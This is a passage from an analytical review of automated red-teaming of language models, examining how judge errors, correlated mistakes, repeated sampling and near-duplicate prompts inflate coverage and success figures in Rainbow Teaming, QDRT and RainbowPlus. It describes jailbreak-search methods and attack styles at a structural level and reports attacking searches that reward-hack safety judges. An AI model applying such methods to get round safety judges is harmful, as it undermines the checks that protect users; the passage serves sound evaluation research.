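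Finally, the calculation treats every label as an independent draw. Attacks in an archive descend from one another, and a judge will probably give ten paraphrases of one prompt the same label. If the 200 attacks consist of 20 families of ten near-copies, there are only 20 independent draws, and expected coverage falls to 19%.

In QDRT, the method of Wang and colleagues, four attacking models each train for 5,000 steps and write new prompts in about half of them. If each of these steps yields one prompt, as in the pseudocode, that makes about 10,000 prompts, or about 700 for each of the 14 risk categories. If 5% of the style labels were wrong and the errors were spread evenly, an attacker that wrote in only one style could reach 97% coverage on QDRT's 11 styles through labelling errors alone, which is within the range of 96% to 98% reported for QDRT.

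The example doesn't show that QDRT's coverage is false. Wang and colleagues also ran REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, with the same judges and the same number of evaluations, and it covered only 58% to 68% of the cells. Errors as frequent and as evenly spread as in the example should have filled most of its archive as well. Either the real errors are rarer or more concentrated, or REINFORCE's prompts were so similar that the judges had few separate chances to mislabel them.

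### Two judges, and the mistakes they share

One safeguard is to admit an attack only if two style judges give it the same label. Suppose each judge is wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A role-play prompt then enters the slang cell only if both judges pick slang, which happens with probability (0.05/9)², or about 1 in 32,000. After 200 attacks, the expected coverage is about 10.6%. However, the method discards about one attack in ten because the judges disagree.

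This depends almost entirely on the judges making independent errors, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, while random choice would give 13%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for models having the same developer. Two strong judges from different companies may therefore be less independent than one would hope.

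*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger effect. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The percentages come from exam-style questions, so they may not carry over to attack styles. But putting them into the calculation can show how sensitive the safeguard is. Each row of the table gives the result for the same 200 role-play attacks.

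| How the two style judges err | Expected coverage (truth: 10%) |
|---|---|
| Independently, with errors spread evenly | 10.6% |
| Wrong together no more often than chance, but then on the same wrong style 60% of the time | 13% |
| Independently, but both only ever confuse role play with hypotheticals | 14% |
| The second judge is wrong on half of the attacks that the first mislabels, and then picks the same wrong style 60% of the time | 36% |
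| The second judge repeats every mistake of the first | 70% |

Agreement between the two judges on a wrong style does little damage if they rarely mislabel the same prompt. It does more damage if both find the same prompts hard to label, which seems likely with attack prompts because anyone would struggle to label a prompt that mixes two styles.

Errors can also repeat when many attacks get their label from one source. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (Hossain, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) applied 912 rewriting strategies to 125 harmful requests, which gave 114,000 prompts. Six language models voted on which of 14 types of cyberattack each request belonged to, and every prompt built from a request inherited that request's category. If the vote gives a request the wrong category, all 912 of its prompts are placed in that same wrong category.

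### How often are category labels wrong?

An error rate of 5% seems too low for risk categories. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) tests models on 3,900 harmful examples, each with a reference label from one of 15 categories. A classifier trained for this task chose the right category for 76.7% of the examples, and GPT-5.4 did so for 73.3%. If the judge is wrong 23% of the time, the row with one real style would reach 70% coverage after about 43 attacks instead of 200.

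The errors in *SafeAtlas-VL* fall somewhere between an even spread across the wrong categories and a single confusion. The classifier recognised 88% of the examples of risky financial practices but only 53% of those about false beliefs. It mislabelled 73 examples of unfair content and called 26 of them (36%) toxic, whereas an even spread would have put about 7% in each wrong category. A grid that used these categories would probably fill a few false cells quickly and the rest more slowly. The examples include images as well as text, so the rates for text prompts may differ.

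There is less evidence on attack styles, but it suggests that judges label them less accurately. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a red-teaming challenge that produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian. People labelled the techniques in each conversation by hand, using seven broad families with finer subdivisions. GPT-5 then labelled 91 conversations in which the attack had worked. On average, it found 22% of the human labels for the seven families, and 26% when its instructions included the list of techniques. The figures were lower for the finer subdivisions.

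GPT-5's task was harder than the one QDRT gives its style judge. GPT-5 had to list every technique likely to work in the next turn of a conversation, while QDRT's judge picks one of 11 styles for a single prompt. *Guarding the Guardrails* also doesn't report how often GPT-5 named a technique that wasn't there, which is the mistake that falsely fills cells. The result therefore doesn't give an error rate for the calculation, but it does show that a recent general-purpose model can disagree badly with people about how an attack works.

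Part of the disagreement comes from the categories themselves. Most conversations in the challenge had several labels, and role play usually appeared with another label. Harm categories have the same problem. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset with about 29,000 human-annotated examples, annotators could assign several categories to one example. The primary category, which serves as the human reference label, is the one that most annotators chose, with ties broken at random.

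When an attack fits more than one category, a judge that has to choose one label may inflate coverage even if every label is defensible. For example, if the judge labels half of a batch of slang-heavy role-play prompts as slang and the other half as role play, one kind of attack fills two cells.

### QDRT's relabelling test

Wang and colleagues tested whether their results depended on using GPT-4.1 as the style judge. They had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model not used in training or the main evaluation, relabel the styles of the same prompts. They then recomputed the QD-scores using the original harm scores.

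| Target | QD-score with GPT-4.1's labels | QD-score with Qwen3.6's labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 102.2 | 96.2 | −5.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.9 | 91.9 | −2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 130.2 | 117.4 | −9.8% |

QDRT stayed ahead of the two reinforcement learning methods in the test on all three targets. Its lead over the runner-up, GFlowNets, grew from 22.0 to 24.5 points on Llama and from 16.9 to 18.2 on Gemma, and shrank from 28.9 to 25.6 on Qwen2.5. This is decent evidence that QDRT didn't win by exploiting quirks of GPT-4.1. Only QDRT was rewarded during training for scoring well with the style judge, so if it had exploited such quirks, a new judge should have lowered its score much more than the other two methods' scores.

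The test provides much less evidence about whether the individual cells are right. Suppose Qwen3.6 labeled every slang prompt as dialect and vice versa. The two judges would then assign different cells to every attack in both columns, but the elites would only swap columns and the QD-score would stay exactly the same. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the judges agreed on a cell, which would have settled this.

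They don't report the new coverage either. Because no cell can contribute more than 1 to the QD-score, the relabelled archives must cover at least 62% of the cells for Llama, 60% for Gemma and 76% for Qwen2.5. With GPT-4.1's labels, coverage was 96%, 98% and 98%. Coverage after relabelling may be close to those values, but the QD-scores alone don't establish that.

It also matters which prompts Qwen3.6 relabelled. Wang and colleagues write that they kept "the generated prompts" fixed, which could mean the stored elites or everything that the attacking models wrote. In the example row with one real style, the first judge has filled seven cells after 200 attacks, six of them falsely. If an independent second judge relabels only the seven elites, it will call nearly all of them role play, so they will fall into one cell and reveal the error. If it relabels all 200 attacks, it will mislabel 5%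 of them itself and also fill about seven cells. The two totals would then match, even though most of the filled cells would be false under both judges.

The small drops in the table are quite reassuring about the style labels if Wang and colleagues relabelled only the elites, but if they relabelled everything, there could still be many false cells.

Qwen3.6 relabelled only the styles, so the risk categories, which come from Llama Guard 3, have had no second opinion.

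### Optimisation against the category judge

The judge's mistakes so far have been accidental, but QDRT's training can also encourage them, because its reward rises with the style judge's probability for the requested style. If that style is slang, the attacking model can raise the probability, and so its reward, either by writing better slang or by learning to use a few words that the judge associates with slang.

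*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), an early use of MAP-Elites, showed that wrong labels can fill an archive. It evolved images against image classifiers, using an archive with one place for each class. A new image replaced the current one if the classifier assigned it to that class with higher confidence. With a classifier for handwritten digits, every run produced images for all ten digits at 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations, but the images looked like static to people. Against a classifier with 1,000 classes of photographs, a version that drew more regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88%. Its images often had some feature of the class, such as the red stitching of a baseball, but people wouldn't have recognised the object.

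Nguyen and colleagues explain that evolution only has to find what distinguishes one class from the others, which may be very little. They also tested the evolved images on a second network. Some fooled both networks with 99.99% confidence, while others fooled only the network they had evolved against. A second judge therefore catches only some of these errors.

QDRT's archive is unlikely to consist of the text equivalent of static, because the classifiers of 2014 were much weaker than today's language models, and an algorithm that can change every pixel has more freedom than one that must write a prompt to which the target responds harmfully. However, the examples that Wang and colleagues print, one per style and chosen for the highest harm score, give some cause to doubt the archive's labels. The prompt filed under technical terms contains no jargon, the one under historical scenario has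 no historical setting, and the one under uncommon dialects is garbled English without any recognisable dialect. Other prompts fit their labels, such as the one under misspellings.

Eleven examples are too few to estimate an error rate. They were also chosen by harm score, which may have made wrong labels more common among them than average, since a strong attack with a wrong label outscores weaker attacks with the right one. An archive selects attacks the same way, keeping the one with the highest harm score in each cell.

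### Rechecking what the archive kept

The retests used to correct the QD-score for lucky trials can also reveal solutions in the wrong cell. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) treat both the quality and the descriptor as values that can vary between evaluations. A single evaluation can therefore put a solution in the wrong cell, and MAP-Elites may leave it there because it never retests elites.

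To find out how much of an archive is luck, Flageat and Cully evaluate every stored solution another 512 times. They take the median quality and the median descriptor, and use these to place the solutions in a new, empty grid. Where several now belong in the same cell, only the best one stays. The sum of quality over this corrected archive is the corrected QD-score, and the share of the original score that disappears is the loss:

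QD-score loss = (QD-score − corrected QD-score) / QD-score

The row with one real style shows how this would affect prompts. Categories have no median, so the most frequent label replaces it. If the style judge's errors are random each time, role play will be the most frequent label for all seven elites. They will then share one cell, and the QD-score will fall from 4.6 to about 1, a loss of 78%.

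MAP-Elites had the largest loss of the methods that Flageat and Cully compared on four simulated robot tasks. Even a version that generated random solutions instead of mutating elites had a smaller loss on three of the four. They explain that mutation produces many similar solutions, and the algorithm keeps testing them until one gets a lucky evaluation. They also cite earlier work which found that MAP-Elites favours solutions whose descriptor varies a lot, because these turn up in several cells. A prompt that mixes slang, role play and an appeal to authority would have the same advantage.

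However, repeated evaluation removes only errors that vary between runs. QDRT's style judge receives only the prompt, and its most probable answer becomes the label. If it mislabels a prompt as slang once, it will probably do so all 512 times, and the corrected archive will contain the same mistake. The risk category also depends on the target's response, which can vary, so sampling more responses would correct some of the errors on that axis. Another model or people would have to check the style labels.

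The robot experiments also suggest that it is better to recheck solutions already in the archive than to evaluate every new one many times before admitting it. Repeated evaluation before entry uses up the budget, and Flageat and Cully found that it held back the search by rejecting unreliable early solutions that could have led to good ones. Flageat and colleagues use a quarter of each generation's evaluations to recheck stored solutions. Their method removes an elite, evaluates it again, and returns it to the cell indicated by all its evaluations so far. Each cell keeps up to eight candidates, so another can replace an elite that turns out to belong elsewhere. On every task they tried, this did at least as well as the best competing method.

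Rechecking the elites also takes little work in red-teaming. A run of Rainbow Teaming produces tens of thousands of candidates but leaves only 100 elites, and QDRT's full grid has 154. Three people could each label all 154 by hand, making 462 judgements in total. If they don't know which cell each prompt came from, their labels would also show how often people agree about these categories.

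## Does a high score in a cell mean that the model really failed?

Even an attack in the correct cell can have the wrong score. Harm judges sometimes label harmless responses unsafe, and an archive that keeps the highest-scoring attack in each cell is especially likely to keep these mistakes.

Suppose the search tries 200 attacks in one cell. Ten get a harmful response, and the harm judge scores these between 0.7 and 0.95. The other 190 get a harmless response. The judge scores almost all of these below 0.3, but it gives 1% of them, or about two, a score of 0.97. The judge is right about 99% of the 200 responses, but the cell's elite is a failed attack, because its 0.97 beats the best working attack's 0.95. A working attack becomes the elite only if the judge makes no such mistake on the 190 harmless responses, which has a probability of 15%.

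The target does fail in this cell, so counting the cell as a success happens to be correct. But a developer who reads the stored attack will find a harmless response and may decide there is nothing to fix. In a cell where the target never fails, the same mistake produces a false success.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if a judge labels 1% of harmless responses unsafe, and its mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one false success in 50 attempts is about 39.5%. A run of Rainbow Teaming sends the target at least 240 prompts per cell on average, which would raise the probability above 90% for the same judge. In practice the mistakes aren't independent. A judge that labels one plain refusal correctly will label similar refusals correctly too, so there are fewer independent chances for a mistake than there are prompts.

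### Rainbow Teaming's human check

Samvelyan and colleagues compared their two harm judges with human labellers. Four of the authors labelled 100 prompt-response pairs in a single session, using the same list of harms as Llama Guard. They didn't know which archives the pairs came from or what success rates to expect.

| Evaluator | Attack success rate on the 100 pairs | Agreement with the human labels |
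|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66% | 81% |
| Llama Guard | 77% | 78% |
| Human annotators | 70% | 83% (with each other) |

Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that both models can stand in for human evaluation, because they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. But the human raters labelled 70% of the responses unsafe, so a judge that labelled every response unsafe would also have agreed with them 70% of the time.

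If the human figures are averages over the four annotators, the table also implies the direction of the errors. GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators on 19 pairs and counted four fewer successes, so it must have labelled 7.5 responses unsafe that people considered safe, and 11.5 safe that people considered unsafe. For Llama Guard, the corresponding numbers are 14.5 and 7.5. Since the annotators considered only 30 responses safe, GPT-4 labelled a quarter of the safe responses unsafe, and Llama Guard nearly half.

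GPT-4's success rate is close to the human one because most of its errors cancel out. But when people read an archive cell by cell, each error matters, and about 19 of 100 verdicts would differ from a person's. Some of those 19 have no clear answer, since the annotators also disagreed with each other on 17% of the pairs.

The pairs came from finished archives, so the check did cover elites. But it mixed archives for Llama 2-chat 7B and 70B, some made with the older system prompt that stresses safety, whereas the success rate of 92% comes from archives made without it. A formula in Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, shows why this matters:

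expected reported success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels unsafe, and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it labels unsafe. On the mixed sample, GPT-4 had a TPR of about 84% and an FPR of 25%. At those rates, it would report a success rate of about 84% even if every attack had worked, but it reported 92%. Chance may explain part of the gap, because 100 pairs is a small sample. GPT-4 may also make fewer errors on the main archives, for example if the target's responses are more blatant without the safety prompt. That would support the 92% figure, but the human check can't confirm it.

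The comparison judge chose the elites in these archives, so they were not selected for GPT-4's or Llama Guard's mistakes. The agreement figures therefore don't show how accurate either model is when it chooses the elites itself.

### Searching with the judge that reports the result

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested a version of Rainbow Teaming in which Llama Guard does choose the elites. A new prompt replaced the current elite whenever Llama Guard gave the response to it a higher probability of being unsafe. The resulting archives had a higher success rate than the usual version's according to Llama Guard, but a lower one according to GPT-4, and the researchers found the prompts worse when they read them. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the search raised the score without improving what the score was supposed to measure. This search also soon reached the maximum score of 1.0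 and then hardly updated the archive, while the usual version kept replacing elites.

Rainbow Teaming addresses this by comparing responses in pairs. Its experiment supports that choice of method but doesn't show that comparing in pairs helped, because the two versions also used different judge models. Llama Guard scored single responses in one, and Llama 2 70B compared pairs in the other. GPT-4 may have rated the second version's archives higher only because Llama Guard's mistakes didn't affect them. Having Llama 2 70B score single responses would have separated the two explanations. A comparison judge also makes mistakes, and a response that it overrates will keep winning.

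QDRT, the method of Wang and colleagues, has the same weakness as the score-based version, because it trains its attacking model on Llama Guard 3's harm score and computes the QD-score from the same score. Relabelling the attack styles left these harm scores unchanged, so that test can't show whether the attacking model learned to exploit them.

Rainbow Teaming's cybersecurity experiment shows how large the error can be. Its grid combined ten tactics, such as reconnaissance, with ten prompt lengths. The judge followed the security benchmark CyberSecEval. Llama 2-chat 70B analysed the output, and CodeLlama 34B then decided whether it was malicious. The final evaluation also used CyberSecEval, so the search was apparently selecting for the evaluator's "malicious" label. The evaluator gave that label to 100% of the archive for all four targets.

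Human experts checked the archives from one run per target and found lower rates:

| Target | CyberSecEval | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 100% | 94% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 100% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 100% | 80% |

Most of the attacks were real, but between 6 and 20 cells in each archive were false successes. Without them, the targets' perfect scores would differ by up to 14 percentage points. The two targets with the most false successes are the models that formed the judge, which may be poor at judging its own output. They are also the two largest targets, so size is another possible explanation. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that cybersecurity needs a better evaluator.

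### How reliable are harm judges?

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 responses, half of which a majority of three people had labeled harmful.

| Judge | Harmful responses labelled safe | Harmless responses labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 12% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |

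They then had a language model rewrite the responses as stories without changing their content. People gave the rewritten responses the same labels as before, but the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones instead of 12%. ShieldGemma missed 70%, and WildGuard 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer than before but labelled more harmless responses unsafe. Each percentage is based on only 50 responses, so the small changes may be due to chance, but the large ones probably aren't.

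This matters for a grid because its columns are often attack styles. Role play and historical scenarios probably get more story-like responses than technical terms do. If the HarmBench classifier judged the responses, role-play attacks could appear less successful than technical ones even if the target model failed equally often on both.

A judge can be equally accurate on two targets that fail equally often and still report different success rates for them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both targets fail half of the time and the judge labels 80% of each target's responses correctly. For one target, it labels 90% of the harmful responses and 30% of the harmless ones unsafe, so the reported success rate is 60%. For the other, it labels 76% and 16% unsafe, so the reported rate is 46%. Anyone comparing two targets, or two columns, therefore needs the judge's false-positive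 and false-negative rates for each.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) comes closer to the conditions in an archive than *Know Thy Judge*, which used an ordinary test set. The 2026 paper ran five attack methods against four targets, and people labelled 6,642 responses that a judge called StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Averaging their scores didn't solve the problem, and for some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

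These judges can still recognise an ordinary refusal. The filter had removed most refusals and left harmless responses that one judge had already misclassified as harmful, and other judges tend to misclassify the same ones. An archive filters its contents in a similar way, so a judge's accuracy on elites may be closer to this result than to the accuracy its developers publish.

It's unclear how often StrongREJECT itself was right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what the counts imply. Either 22% or 78% of the responses that passed the filter were therefore harmful. The paper also says that the number of responses falls as the harm level rises, which fits 22% better.

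### What counts as a failure?

Judges also give different results because they use different definitions. In Samvelyan and colleagues' JailbreakBench experiment, Llama Guard classified 66 prompts as successful, but JailbreakBench's classifier found only 8. Without human labels, nobody can tell how much of this gap comes from stricter criteria and how much from mistakes.

Mitra's harm judge only checks for refusal phrases, which is about the weakest test possible. Nguyen and colleagues tried a similar rule on attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. The rule counted 96% of these attacks as successful, while a language model that also checked whether the response was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from one target, Vicuna 7B, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.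 Mitra's archive has an axis for encodings such as Base64. A target that decodes a request without answering it would also pass the refusal check, so Mitra's compliant cells may include some of these responses.

Sometimes the request itself is harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy if the target had complied. An evolving archive could also collect harmless requests, because a mutator can soften a request until a safe model has no reason to refuse it.

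The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect the score. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Even versions with the same structure and framing produced rates that differed by up to 20.1 percentage points.

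Most of this probably comes from copyright, where the rate moved by 39.6 points. It moved by no more than 5.4 points in any other category, and not at all for harassment. Rainbow Teaming's safety grid has no copyright category, so rewording might change its verdicts much less. Zhang had no human labels, so he couldn't tell which version was most accurate.

Writing a better definition of harm into a judge's instructions may not be enough to change its verdicts. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the safety definition departed from what they already treated as unsafe. For Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan and colleagues had to write new Llama Guard instructions for four of their ten risk categories, and Llama Guard may have judged those rows by its existing standard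 of harm instead.

### Asking the target more than once

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can get a refusal one time and a harmful response the next. Samvelyan and colleagues counted a JailbreakBench prompt as successful if any of four responses was harmful, because real users also retry. The table shows how this rule affects a cell's result if the responses are independent.

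| Rate per response | One response | Any of 4 | Any of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | nearly 100% |

The rate in the left column can be how often the target really fails or how often the judge wrongly labels a harmless response unsafe, and both grow in the same way. If the target never failed, a judge that mislabels 5% of harmless responses would still give 19% of cells a false success under the any-of-four rule.

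The rule also hides how reliable an attack is. When Samvelyan and colleagues retested finished archives on their original targets, between 90% and 96% of the prompts succeeded at least once in four tries. If all the attacks were equally reliable, a success rate of only 44% to 55% per try would produce these figures. Some elites may work much less often, since one lucky response is enough to put a prompt in the archive.

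Repeated sampling does find real failures, though. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B 50 harmful requests without any attack. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% under all three of their evaluation methods. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% under the refusal-phrase rule, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under the language model with stricter criteria. An informal manual review found at least one success for about 42% of the requests. Sampling each request only once had therefore missed many real failures, but the refusal-phrase rule and the classifier also counted many false successes.

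The randomness of the target's responses also affects the result. Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 chat models with different sampling settings. The success rate for single responses stayed around 20%, except at the highest temperatures, where responses are most random. The rate at which at least one of 49 responses succeeded rose steadily with temperature. More randomness made some prompts succeed less often, but it also made prompts that had never worked succeed occasionally, and 49 tries are often enough to catch an occasional success.

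Whether a cell should count as a failure after one successful attack in 50 tries depends on the use. For a public chatbot with millions of users, a failure rate of 2% is serious. A developer deciding what to repair first would rather know the rate, which an any-of-K verdict doesn't give.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that making many attempts can produce a misleading success rate. One of its attack methods, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false successes. The correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that people confirm. If a judge with 80% precision marks 90 cells as successful, about 72 of them are real successes. The correction doesn't account for real successes the judge missed or show which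 of the 90 are false.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore also recommends collecting several responses that the judge labels unsafe before counting a request as a success. If the judge's precision is 50%, a single flagged response has a 50% chance of being actually unsafe, but the chance that at least one of five is unsafe is 97%. RainbowPlus already keeps many attacks per cell, so it could apply this without changing its search. However, the 97% again depends on the judge's mistakes being independent, which is unrealistic if the five attacks are paraphrases of one prompt.

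## Do different cells hold different attacks?

Paraphrases of one prompt can also end up in different cells. Because the categories overlap, slight variations of one attack can fill much of a grid, even if every label is defensible and every verdict is correct.

Suppose a role-play attack about fraud works against a target. The mutator is told to produce a fraud attack that uses slang, so it adds slang and keeps the story. The new prompt does use slang, and the target still gives a harmful response. The mutator can add misspellings, an appeal to sympathy or a historical setting in the same way, until one story fills the whole fraud row. Changing the topic then carries the story into the other rows. In the extreme case, all 100 cells hold the same story, and the target has one weakness: it answers harmful requests when they come inside a story.

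Wang and colleagues note that an attack style usually transfers easily from one risk category to another. In QDRT, they therefore divide the styles among four attacking models and have each model use its styles on all 14 risk categories. If they are right about transfer, the 14 cells for one style may often hold the same trick applied to different topics. A full archive of 154 cells could then contain closer to 11 tricks than 154.

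A developer can find out whether the slang matters by removing it. If the attack works just as well in plain English, the slang cell doesn't show a weakness to slang.

### Rainbow Teaming without its similarity filter

Samvelyan and colleagues saw that overlapping categories could fill their archive with nearly identical prompts, so Rainbow Teaming drops a new prompt if its BLEU score against its parent reaches 0.6. They tested the filter by comparing archives made with and without it, averaging over three runs.

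| Measure | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate over the archive, according to GPT-4 | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

On each of the last four measures, a higher number means that the prompts are more alike.

Self-BLEU calculates how many of each prompt's word sequences, usually one to four words long, also occur in the other prompts. It combines the results into a score between 0 and 1 for each prompt, then averages these scores. A prompt with a word-for-word copy elsewhere in the archive scores 1, so at most 42 of the 100 prompts can have such a copy if the average is 0.42, and at most 79 if it is 0.79.

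The compression ratio is the size of the archive's text divided by its size after compression with gzip, which replaces repeated passages with short pointers to an earlier occurrence. The filtered archive shrinks to about 32% of its original size and the unfiltered one to about 16%. If both archives are the same length, the unfiltered one contains roughly half as much non-repeated text.

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two prompts share in the same order, even with other words in between. BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context, so synonyms also count as similar. Both scores rose without the filter, so the archives differ in more than their exact phrases.

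The unfiltered archive's success rate was seven percentage points higher, so it would look better on that measure alone. Samvelyan and colleagues explain that without the filter, the search reuses very effective prompts in several cells. The differences in success rate and self-BLEU are much larger than the variation between runs, since the standard error is 0.01 for both success rates and at most 0.04 for self-BLEU.

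Some of the extra successes may be about the wrong topic, because GPT-4, unlike Llama Guard, doesn't check that a response fits the cell's risk category. The comparison gives only success rates as judged by GPT-4.

Samvelyan and colleagues point out that nearly identical prompts still help to discover failures that don't depend on the category. If one prompt works for all ten risk categories with only the topic changed, the developer has found a single weakness that affects every category. Counting it as ten exaggerates the number of weaknesses and hides how general this one is.

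### What the filter lets through

The filter compares wording, which can change a lot while the meaning stays the same. Suppose a parent prompt has 20 different words. The mutator replaces the last four words with a new topic, or it replaces every fifth word with a synonym. Both changes affect four words, but the synonyms break up many more of the longer sequences. The standard BLEU formula multiplies the shares of matching sequences of one, two, three and four words and takes the fourth root:

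new topic at the end: (16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17)^(1/4) ≈ 0.78

every fifth word a synonym: (16/20 × 12/19 × 8/18 × 4/17)^(1/4) ≈ 0.48

With a limit of 0.6, the filter drops the prompt with the new topic and keeps the one that means the same as its parent.

The filter also compares a new prompt only with its parent. Two prompts can be almost identical as long as each differs from its own parent, whether or not they share one, and a grandchild can return to its grandparent's wording. Self-BLEU counts this repetition because it compares each prompt with the whole archive, so the filtered archive's score of 0.42 includes any repetition the filter missed.

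Comparing every new prompt with all 100 elites would catch more copies and take little compute compared with running the language models. But it would also make it harder to discover that one prompt works in every cell, because once one cell stored the prompt, the comparison would keep it out of the others.

### Many attacks in one cell

Keeping only one elite per cell causes the opposite problem, because it hides variety within the cell. Suppose the search finds two working attacks for fraud by role play. One works because the target fails to detect the fraud, and the other because the target treats anything in a story as harmless. Rainbow Teaming keeps the attack whose response the comparison judge rates as more harmful and discards the other. A developer who repairs the weakness behind the stored attack may never learn about the other one. Coverage is the same whether the search found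 one working attack for the cell or fifty, and the QD-score counts only the elite.

Samvelyan and colleagues suggest storing several prompts in each cell as a possible extension. QDRT does this during training, but the archive that Wang and colleagues use to compute the scores keeps only the best prompt per cell.

RainbowPlus keeps every attack that passes its minimum score. Dang and colleagues report that it produced 10,418 unique prompts against Ministral-8B, compared with Rainbow Teaming's 100. But Rainbow Teaming has 100 cells that hold one prompt each, so it could not have stored more than 100, however many working attacks it found.

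"Unique" is also a weak condition here. RainbowPlus adds new prompts to a cell by set union, which removes only exact duplicates, so two prompts that differ by a comma both count as unique. Each cell has its own set, so the same prompt could also count once in each of two cells. The only other safeguard is a BLEU comparison with the parent prompt. In each iteration, the mutator writes 20 candidates from one parent, and the pseudocode never compares the candidates with each other. Read literally, the pseudocode accepts all 20 for scoring if any one of them differs enough from the parent, although the accompanying text describes selecting a distinct subset.

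The run had 1,000 iterations, so the mutator wrote about 20,000 candidates, and roughly half of them ended up in the archive. The total therefore depends heavily on how many candidates the mutator writes. A smaller experiment against Llama 2 7B Chat, with 50 iterations, shows this more directly:

| Candidates per iteration | Prompts stored | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 28% |
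| 5 | 67 | 27% |
| 10 | 120 | 24% |
| 20 | 277 | 28% |
| 30 | 429 | 29% |

The number of stored prompts grew almost in proportion to the number written. If each stored prompt exposed a distinct weakness, that growth should slow as the search runs out of new weaknesses. Fifty iterations may have been too few to exhaust the target's weaknesses, but storing near-copies of the same attacks would produce the same pattern.

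### The diversity score of RainbowPlus

Dang and colleagues also measure diversity, with a score based on self-BLEU:

Diverse-Score = 1 − self-BLEU

The diversity score uses only single words, not longer sequences. Against Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus and Rainbow Teaming both scored 0.84. However, the RainbowPlus score comes from a variant that keeps only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, because scoring the full archive required too much computation. The diversity of the full archive's 10,418 prompts is therefore unknown.

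The full archive has about 54 million pairs of prompts, while a set of 100 prompts has only 4,950. But an average cell holds about 104 prompts, or roughly 5,400 pairs, so measuring the diversity inside one cell would have taken about as much work as the measurement Dang and colleagues made. It would also have shown whether the extra prompts add variety.

The highest success rate in the abstract, 95.55%, comes from the same reduced variant. The full archive's success rate on the same dataset was 87.39%. So no single archive in the study had 10,418 prompts, a success rate of 95.55% and a Diverse-Score of 0.84.

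The score may also stay high despite a lot of repetition. Dang and colleagues describe their self-BLEU as a measure of pairwise similarity, which may mean that it is an average over all pairs. If so, in an archive of 100 prompts with ten near-copies of each of ten templates, only 450 of the 4,950 pairs, or 9%, would be near-copies. If those pairs have a similarity of 1 and all others have a similarity of 0.1, the average is about 0.18 and the Diverse-Score is 0.82, compared with 0.90 for 100 unrelated prompts. A score of 0.84 could therefore come from an archive with little more than a dozen templates.

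The usual self-BLEU compares each prompt with all the others at once. It would be close to 1 for the same ten templates, because every prompt has a near-copy somewhere, so it is much better at revealing duplicates. Because the two measures can differ this much, figures from different papers may not be comparable. Rainbow Teaming's Diverse-Score of 0.84 corresponds to a self-BLEU of 0.16, but Samvelyan and colleagues report 0.42 for their own archives. The two studies also used different targets and mutators, so the gap doesn't show which archives were more varied.

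### Should wording, meaning or strategy count?

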